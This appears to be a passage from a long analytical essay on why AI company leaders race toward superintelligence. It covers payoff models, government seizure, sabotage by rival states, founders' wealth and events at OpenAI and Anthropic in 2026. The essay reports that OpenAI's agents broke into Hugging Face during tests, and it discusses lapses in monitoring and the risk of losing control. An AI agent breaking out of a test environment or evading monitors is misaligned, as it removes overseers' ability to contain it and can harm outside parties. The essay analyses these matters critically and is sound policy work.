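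A disaster short of a permanent loss of control could also wipe out the gain. Nolan reports a warning in the prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If a company worth $2 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose their entire stake and the victims would still be $3 trillion short. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so a gamble can look better to them than to everyone else.

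### What a government could take

The payoff formula describes a game between companies, and many people who work on AI also treat governments as background when they think about the future. This leaves out how governments would respond to a winner. A month after one developer built a controlled superintelligence, another could build an uncontrolled one. To prevent that, the winner would have to stop everyone else in the world, or get governments to do it. A company that could stop everyone alone would have power over every government, including its own, and no government is likely to wait for that to happen.

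Developers have asked for some of the measures a government might take. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring outside testing of powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and letting the government block models that present unacceptable risks. He thinks stricter measures may be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he suggests paying them an income out of taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. A leader who expected and wanted to keep all the benefit would have little reason to propose this. But licensing can also protect established companies, since a test that a large company can easily afford may keep a smaller competitor out.

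Governments can tax profits much more heavily than they do now. During the Second World War, the United States taxed what it considered companies' excess profits at up to 95%. If a superintelligence put millions of people out of work, politicians would have a strong reason to try a similar tax, and a company that owed its fortune to one product would be easy to target.

A government can also restrict what a company sells. In June 2026, US export controls halted Anthropic's newest models. A developer in that position loses sales but still has to pay for its data centres.

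The government could also direct a company. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and the company has asked for a rehearing. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the government's attitude may damage its relations with customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The dispute was over models far weaker than a superintelligence, which the military would want much more.

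The government could take the company over, perhaps cheaply. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the US constitution lets the government seize private property, including shares, if it pays fair compensation. To control an ordinary company, it would have to buy just over half the shares. At Anthropic, special shares with no claim on the company's profits give the founders 50.1% of the votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to appoint most of the board. The government could control Anthropic by seizing only those shares, and might owe far less than the $1.4 trillion the company hoped to be worth when it went public.

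Porcaro calls this a hypothesis and thinks it unlikely to happen soon. Shareholders would sue, engineers might leave, and a court might reject such an unusual approach. Investors do not seem worried either. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November and they opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). People who expected the government to seize the company for little compensation would not have paid that much. But most investors are probably buying a share of the next few years' sales, so the share price is weak evidence of what a government would do once a company had a superintelligence.

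The closest precedent is nuclear energy. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors that produced plutonium for the Manhattan Project, for a fee of one dollar. In 1946 Congress gave the government ownership of all fissile material and the plants that produced it, and private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. DuPont's fee is an extreme case, because the company was a contractor that had wanted to avoid looking like a war profiteer. AI is also already a huge private industry, unlike nuclear energy at the time. Still, the precedent suggests that the more decisive a technology is, the less likely a state is to leave it in private hands. A leader who expects superintelligence to bring overwhelming power should therefore expect to keep a smaller share of that power.

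A friendly government could instead add to the winner's gain by buying its services, giving it land and electricity for data centres, protecting it from spies and keeping competitors out. The company would still depend on the government's goodwill, and would probably have to give it a say in how the AI is used.

### Sabotage by other states

Foreign governments can tax and regulate an American developer's business in their countries, and they might attack the developer before it reached superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no major power would sit by while a rival built a superintelligence, because the rival might dominate everyone else if it kept control and would endanger everyone if it didn't. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, first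 with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then by bombing the data centres if those failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think the great powers are already in it, and want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

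If they are right, a developer would become more likely to lose its data centres as it approached a decisive advantage, because its lead would frighten others.

Critics, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, doubt that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project would work as well as nuclear deterrence. Everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has begun, but a state may not know how close a rival's AI is to superintelligence, or which training run would reach it. A cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks. Bombs can destroy chips, but the researchers' ideas and any copies of the model stored elsewhere would survive. A state that bombed data centres in a nuclear-armed country would also risk war.

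These objections make sabotage a less reliable way to stop a winning developer, but they don't make the developer much safer. An attack is harder to predict when the red line is uncertain, and one that fails to stop the project could still start a war in which the company's owners lose a great deal. Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence work, may think the threat applies only to government projects or to a bid for sole control, or he may consider the risk worth taking.

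### What another fortune is worth

Even a company that kept a large share of the benefit would divide it among many people. Anthropic's seven co-founders held about $99 billion of stock at the last private price, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). That is roughly 1.5% of the company each. The table shows how much of $100 of benefit to society would reach one co-founder, using Nordhaus's average and the current US corporate tax rate of 21%.

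| | Amount left |
| --- | --- |
| Benefit to society | $100 |
| Kept by the developer | $2.20 |
| After corporate tax | $1.74 |
| One co-founder's share | 2.6 cents |
| After giving away 80% | 0.5 cents |

On a benefit of $10 trillion a year, 2.6 cents in every $100 would still come to $2.6 billion a year. The last row is also uncertain because, according to the prospectus, the giving pledge is voluntary and revocable. A donor who chooses where billions of dollars go also still has a good deal of influence.

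How much a person should want that money depends on how quickly its value falls as they get richer. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion then adds as much as going from $10,000 to $1 million, because both multiply wealth by 100. Most people would probably say that the value of money falls faster than this, since the smaller gain would free someone from worrying about rent, while the larger one might only buy more luxuries. If γ, the measure of that fall used earlier, is 2 instead of 1 (the logarithmic case), going from $10,000 to $1 million is worth 100,000 times as much as going from $1 billion to $100 billion.

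The co-founders were worth about $20 billion each after the share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. Suppose one of them could stake everything except $1 million on a chance of $2 trillion. If satisfaction is logarithmic in wealth, the gamble would be worthwhile only if the chance of winning was above 68%. With γ at 2, the chance would have to be above 99.99%. Racing may risk the founder's life as well as money, which strengthens the earlier case that racing mainly to get richer is a mistake.

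### Reasons that have little to do with money

Greg Brockman's private journal is the best-known record of an AI leader thinking about money. He testified at the Musk trial that OpenAI's mission was his first priority, but in the journal he had considered how he might make a billion dollars. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* puts his fortune at about $30 billion. The journal and the testimony are compatible, since someone can want a fortune and want something else more. He also kept working at OpenAI long after passing his target. Either he has other motives or his target rose, as often happens when people compare themselves with others who are richer.

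Power is probably a stronger motive than money for some leaders. Musk demanded initial control of OpenAI in 2017, and in 2025 he led a group of investors who offered $97 billion for its nonprofit's assets. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their money, but they arranged to keep 50.1% of the votes through a share that pays them nothing. They would say they need the votes to protect the mission. That may well be true, but it still means that control matters more to them than money. Additional power may also lose its value more slowly than additional money, because whoever has slightly more power than everyone else can overrule them.

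Curiosity and fame matter too. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the work because he loved it, though he had a small indirect stake through an investment fund. In 2015, when Geoffrey Hinton was working part-time at Google, *The New Yorker* quoted him explaining why he continued with research he thought might end badly: "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hassabis already has a Nobel Prize, for predicting the structures of proteins with AI, but the person who built the first superintelligence would be more famous than any laureate. We know about these motives only from what people say about themselves and what others infer from their careers.

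A leader who wants to live much longer, or to see what a superintelligence can do, could get most of that from a rival's controlled win. These motives raise R almost as much as V, so they give the leader little reason to be first. Fame and power, however, require winning. Wanting to stop a worse winner lowers R, which makes V's exact size less important because the leader would race even if V were modest.

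Competition wouldn't take away a winner's power or fame as it would profit, but a government might. A leader who wants to shape the future, or to make sure that someone trustworthy controls the AI, would lose the ability to do so if a president took over the company soon after it won. Leaders who race for unselfish reasons are therefore relying heavily on a guess about what their government will do. If they expect it to take charge, they should compare that government, rather than themselves, with the rival they fear.

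### The winnings they already have

The founders of these companies have already benefited greatly from the race, whatever happens next. Anthropic's staff gained $430 billion from the share sale without having built a superintelligence, and the company now has more people worth over $100 million than Los Angeles does, according to *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* (Fore, 2026). Its leaders have also become famous, and heads of government take their calls.

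The payoff formula leaves out such gains, which can reverse its result. In the example at the start of this section, with V at 60 and c at 50%, abstaining beat racing by 2.5 points. If the money and fame gained along the way were worth 3 points to the leader, racing would be the better selfish choice. Someone who joined the race in 2021 with modest hopes of superintelligence and accurate fears about control might therefore have judged their own interests correctly.

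This is a good argument for having started, but a weaker one for continuing. Founders keep the money they have already banked whether or not they continue, so only what they would gain over the next few years should count. But most of their wealth is still on paper. International Business Times' *Dario Amodei Net Worth* (2026) reports that a 9.1% fall in the share price cut Amodei's paper fortune soon after the sale. An announcement that Anthropic was leaving the race would surely cut it by much more.

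Stopping could thus cost founders a fortune they already think of as theirs. If satisfaction is logarithmic in wealth, falling from $20 billion to $2 billion hurts as much as rising to $200 billion would help. If γ is 2, the fall hurts ten times as much as the rise would help. Founders who no longer care about getting richer may still race to avoid getting poorer, even though $2 billion would buy almost anything they could want.

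## What developers' actions and internal disputes in 2026 reveal about their beliefs

In 2026 the heads of the leading labs began calling for the AI race to slow down. Their companies kept releasing stronger models, and in November Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record. Leaders give up little by asking for restraint, so their companies' later actions are better evidence of what they believe.

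### Three explanations for the same warnings

One explanation is that the leaders misjudged the danger and are changing course as new evidence comes in. Another is that they have judged the danger correctly for years but cannot reduce it much by stopping on their own. The third is that they don't believe their own warnings and issue them to impress customers or ward off stricter rules.

| Explanation | What leaders should do if it is right | What would count against it |
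| --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | Change course after particular evidence, and take more care even if rivals don't | Changes that cost them nothing |
| Trap | Press for binding rules, offer to stop if others do, and take any precaution that costs little speed | Refusing an agreement they could verify, or skipping cheap precautions |
| Insincerity | Warn when it helps the business, and resist rules that would bind them | Warnings in private, or at real cost |

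The same person can fit more than one row. A leader might have misjudged how well tests contain a model, be unable to slow the race, and be less than candid about a bill in Congress. The companies may also differ from one another.

### From an option to pause to a call to slow down

Anthropic argued in June that the world should have the option to pause AI development. In July, the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* put forward the phrase that Amodei later adopted. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month, and METR published its investigation on 26 August. OpenAI paused some training in response.

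Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* went further than OpenAI's leaders usually had. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He promised that OpenAI would hold back scaling on its own as needed, but thought this would not be enough unless outsiders also enforced safety standards on everyone.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports him saying that those developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Coxon had no obvious reason to protect Anthropic's reputation, so his account of his former colleagues' beliefs is useful evidence that the staff, at least, are sincere.

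Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, a few days after Coxon resigned. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatical collective. He proposed three steps. First, developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

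Trent reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within hours. But a slowdown needs more than agreement among the leaders. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, since competitors who agree to limit what they produce usually break antitrust law. This obstacle is real, but it also suits anyone who wants credit for offering to slow down when nobody can accept the offer.

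### What Amodei thought in January

In January Amodei wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is too simple to suppress, and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. Axios quoted him calling AI's value a trap, because the prize is so great that civilisation will find it very hard to accept any restraint.

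The change by September was smaller than these words suggest. The January essay already allowed for a modest slowdown, in which democracies would deny their rivals advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. His two reasons for calling a big slowdown untenable also still applied, since the recipe was no harder to follow and China had not agreed to stop. The main change was in his view of the danger, as the correction explanation predicts.

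However, he had foreseen part of this. In January he thought AI might be only a year or two from building its successors without human help, so the acceleration that alarmed him in September was something he expected, but it came early. He could therefore have asked for embedded evaluators in January, before any agents had broken into anything.

The numbers in the September plan are also a problem. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A slowdown of that length would use up the whole lead and more, unless China slowed down too or export controls held it back. His plan includes both, but without them the January objection still applies.

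Amodei maintains that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable point about research, but it doesn't account for how long agreements take. Governments and developers could have spent the three years since then working out how to inspect a data centre, which doesn't require a dangerous model.

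### What followed by December

On 29 September, Trump gathered the heads of the industry at the White House to sign what he called a "morally binding" accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document. It sets out four kinds of checks on developers, among them independent oversight by the board and evaluators from outside the company. Amodei described it as only a start. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

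| What the leaders asked for | What existed by early December |
| --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators inside each company | Evaluators at work in Anthropic, and encouragement in the accord |
| Limits on pace among democratic developers | No agreement |
| Coordination with China | A channel for reporting incidents, with no limit on development |
| Mandatory federal safety rules | Proposals only |
| A limit on self-improvement | A voluntary trial at Anthropic |

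OpenAI launched a set of more autonomous products on the day of the accord. Altman said OpenAI would delay its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A company that can raise that much privately gives up little by staying off the stock market, although it does avoid the pressure of quarterly results.

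OpenAI's most substantial step was to hold back technology. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026) reported at the end of September that the company had paused training of its most advanced model and would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. By 18 November, customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked among the top two models. Withholding GPT-6.1 was a serious precaution if OpenAI spent those seven weeks fixing the problems with it, but otherwise only a short delay. Google DeepMind, whose chairman, Hassabis, had endorsed Amodei's essay, released four models in seven weeks that autumn.

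Anthropic's lobbying looked weaker on safety than its essays. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the bill would let courts block a model for 45 days, and that the draft was last edited on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. He argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than under current law, and that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won.

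Within days, Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). By the end of November, Amodei wanted the law to block models that reach certain capability levels without matching safety improvements, and to let states go further than Congress in most areas. He may have drafted a weak bill because he thought only a weak one could pass. But the stronger version appeared after the leak, and a company that wanted strict rules would not normally need its critics to ask for them.

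### What a six-week delay costs

Anthropic took the clearest unilateral step of the year on 30 November. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), it had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was still dissatisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff into alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

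Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The payoff formula gives an idea of what such a delay would reveal about a leader's beliefs. Take the leader from the first example, whose company has an 80% chance of keeping control (c). A rival's chance (r) is 60%, and racing is worth 60.5. Suppose that a six-week delay cuts the company's chance of being first from 25% to 20%. The delay is then worthwhile only if it raises c to at least 86.5%. A leader who privately thought the company was certain to keep control would expect waiting to add no safety and to lose 2.3 points.

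Such a leader might still delay if the publicity was worth more than 2.3 points, and it may have been. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day, adding roughly $250 billion to its value. The announcement may not have caused the rise, since rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had found a way to defeat encryption. Amodei also couldn't have been sure how investors would react. Even so, a sacrifice is weaker evidence of belief when investors reward it.

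Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggests the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait matters more as AI gets faster, because it limits how often a developer can use a new model to help build the next one. If research took no time, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four.

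If Amodei thinks that about 60 days is right for everybody, competition is the obvious reason for adopting only 14 unilaterally. The 46-day difference is then a rough measure, by his own judgment, of how much caution is lost to competition. A sceptic would reply that someone who wanted to look careful without giving up much would also choose 14.

### Engineers at 1 in 100, managers at 1 in 100,000

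A leader can make a sensible decision about risk only if people lower down report problems and the leader listens. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000.

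If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. It lost two in 135 flights before it retired the fleet in 2011. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights was about one in a million by the managers' estimate and 39% by the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. The engineers were probably too optimistic as well, since NASA later put the risk on the earliest flights at roughly 1 in 10.

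Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers believed their own estimate of the shuttle's safety. He thought they might have exaggerated it to secure funding, or might have sincerely believed it because of "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. People outside an AI company have far less access to its leaders than Feynman had to NASA, so they would probably find it even harder to tell insincerity from misjudgment.

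The managers also misread their near misses. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, and because those flights landed safely, managers took the damage as a sign that the seals had a safety margin. AI developers could make the same error with test incidents that did little harm. Amodei warns against dismissing the Hugging Face break-in just because nobody was hurt.

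*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* report in The Straits Times, describes two employees who emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the releases on schedule, and the employees said that no new safeguards followed. These executives had received the warnings directly, unlike the senior officials who approved the Challenger launch. The night before that launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. Their own managers overruled them after NASA officials objected, and the senior officials never heard about the dispute.

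So the executives knew about the concern and gave more weight to the deadline. How much Altman knew is less clear. According to 凤凰网, employees said that Brockman and the company's head of security made many of the everyday security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved. If that is right, Altman, who has the most influence over whether OpenAI races, may have had a poor basis for estimating c.

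Executives at a large company receive many warnings, and most probably come to nothing, so two emails that turned out to be right are a selective sample. Better monitoring might also have caught the agents sooner without stopping them from getting out. But Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces internal complaints about security back to before ChatGPT's release in 2022, which makes this look less like one unlucky decision. OpenAI told the *Times* that it takes every report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. It also said it had slowed some of its development, according to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

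### Leaving, being fired and speaking up

OpenAI already had a poor record of hearing bad news. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, the press reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although he expected this to cost about 85% of his family's wealth. After the reports, OpenAI dropped the policy and let him keep the shares. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. If that is true, it is another example of important information not reaching the top.

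On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him the problem was how he had done it. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

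Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing the messages. A company is entitled to protect secrets, especially when spies want them, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But the people OpenAI dismissed had done work that bears unusually directly on c. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. Korbak had also been among the most outspoken about how hard GPT-6 Astra is to monitor.

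Even if the firings were justified, they could make the company's estimates less accurate. Suppose 100 employees each have a 10% chance of noticing a particular fatal flaw. If all of them would report it, the company will almost certainly learn of it. If the firings leave only five willing to report it, the chance falls to 41%. Ten days before it announced the firings, OpenAI signed an accord that called for outside evaluators, but they don't fully solve this problem because they depend on staff to tell them where to look.

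Some evidence from Anthropic points the other way. Hubinger admitted under his own name that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic also invited METR to read internal data and interview staff, and METR published the unwelcome estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. NASA's managers allowed no comparable openness before the Challenger disaster.

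Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and Coxon spoke to them. Some of these critics think Anthropic has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. The staff transfers and the training delay came after the criticism, but Anthropic might have made both changes anyway, so they don't show that it acts on the criticism it allows.

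Feynman's method would help show how well bad news reaches a lab's leaders. He asked three engineers and their manager to write down, separately, the chance that a shuttle engine would fail. The engineers' answers were around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager at first avoided giving a number, but when pressed said about 1 in 100,000. METR, or any evaluator with an employee's access, could ask everyone at a lab to estimate c by anonymous ballot and publish the median at each level of seniority. A single public estimate, such as the 70% risk of extinction that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave, can't show whether Altman's "very low" differs from what most of his staff would say.

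### How the explanations fare

The idea that developers are wholly insincere about AI risk fits the record worst. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, and OpenAI's founders worried about AGI in private emails before they had a product to advertise. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, and OpenAI became famous with ChatGPT instead. It is easier to believe that developers are insincere about the remedies they propose. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive proposed a slowdown, and a slowdown that keeps the companies in the same order benefits the leader. The leaked bill is the best evidence for this suspicion. Karpf also argues that even a sincere industry should not police itself.

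The trap explains why four leaders could agree in a weekend but still have nothing binding by December. It also explains Anthropic's 14 days. It is a weaker explanation for mistakes that competition did not require. In the payoff formula, any precaution that raises c without lowering the chance of being first increases the payoff, so a trapped leader with accurate beliefs should take all such precautions. Checking whether a test was connected to the internet would have taken Anthropic very little effort. OpenAI's executives could at least say that better monitoring would have slowed them down.

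Misjudgment could therefore explain a good deal of the developers' behaviour, and there is some direct evidence from 2026 that they have been correcting it. After the break-in, OpenAI demanded stronger proof of aligned behaviour during training, and Amodei said which events had changed his mind. The correction has been limited, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes but says its record "validates the overall strategy".

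That strategy depends on d, the extra care rivals would take if Anthropic stayed out. Amodei believes Anthropic makes its competitors safer because they copy its practices to win over recruits and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies soon take more interest in those practices. If he is right, d is negative. If d is −0.05 and every company has a 50% chance of keeping control, racing is worth 46.25 and abstaining 40.5, so even a developer no safer than its rivals should race.

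In 2023, OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, which supports Amodei's case for Anthropic's participation. But both companies have since loosened their pledges, and Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. He has revised his view of the danger but, so far, not the belief that makes Anthropic's participation look helpful, so the revision does little to test whether the company should be racing at all.

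There is too little evidence about Google, Meta and xAI to choose. Hassabis and Musk endorsed a slowdown, but Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind's daily operations, and neither man's company is known to have delayed a model as a result.

### Actions that would reveal more

An action reveals a belief when it would be unwise for anyone who believed otherwise. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign meets that standard, but most of the leaders' actions in 2026 don't, because they were brief, easy to reverse or good for the company's image.

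A developer could show that it is trapped in a race by giving the US government a signed offer to stop training models above a stated level once named rivals do the same, under inspection. Making the offer to the government might also ease the antitrust problem. The developer would give up nothing if the rivals refused but a great deal if they accepted, so a leading developer that only wanted to look willing to stop would be taking a risk.

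The clearest sign that a developer worried about control would be a long delay that earned it no praise. A developer could also negotiate and pay for the right to cancel chip orders if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's spending commitments will make stopping more expensive every year, so a leader who seriously expected to need to stop should want that right.

If a developer let outside evaluators halt a training run, that would be valuable, but it would reveal less about its leader's beliefs than it seems to. A leader who was sure of keeping control would expect to pass the evaluators' tests, and might agree to them more readily than a worried leader would. A refusal would reveal more, because it would suggest that the leader expected to fail or didn't trust the evaluators.

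Anthropic is due to decide on its next model in January. Its shares rose when it announced the initial six-week delay. If its safety work is still behind by then and a competitor has released a better model, a further delay would cost it more and would be much stronger evidence that its leaders mean what they say.
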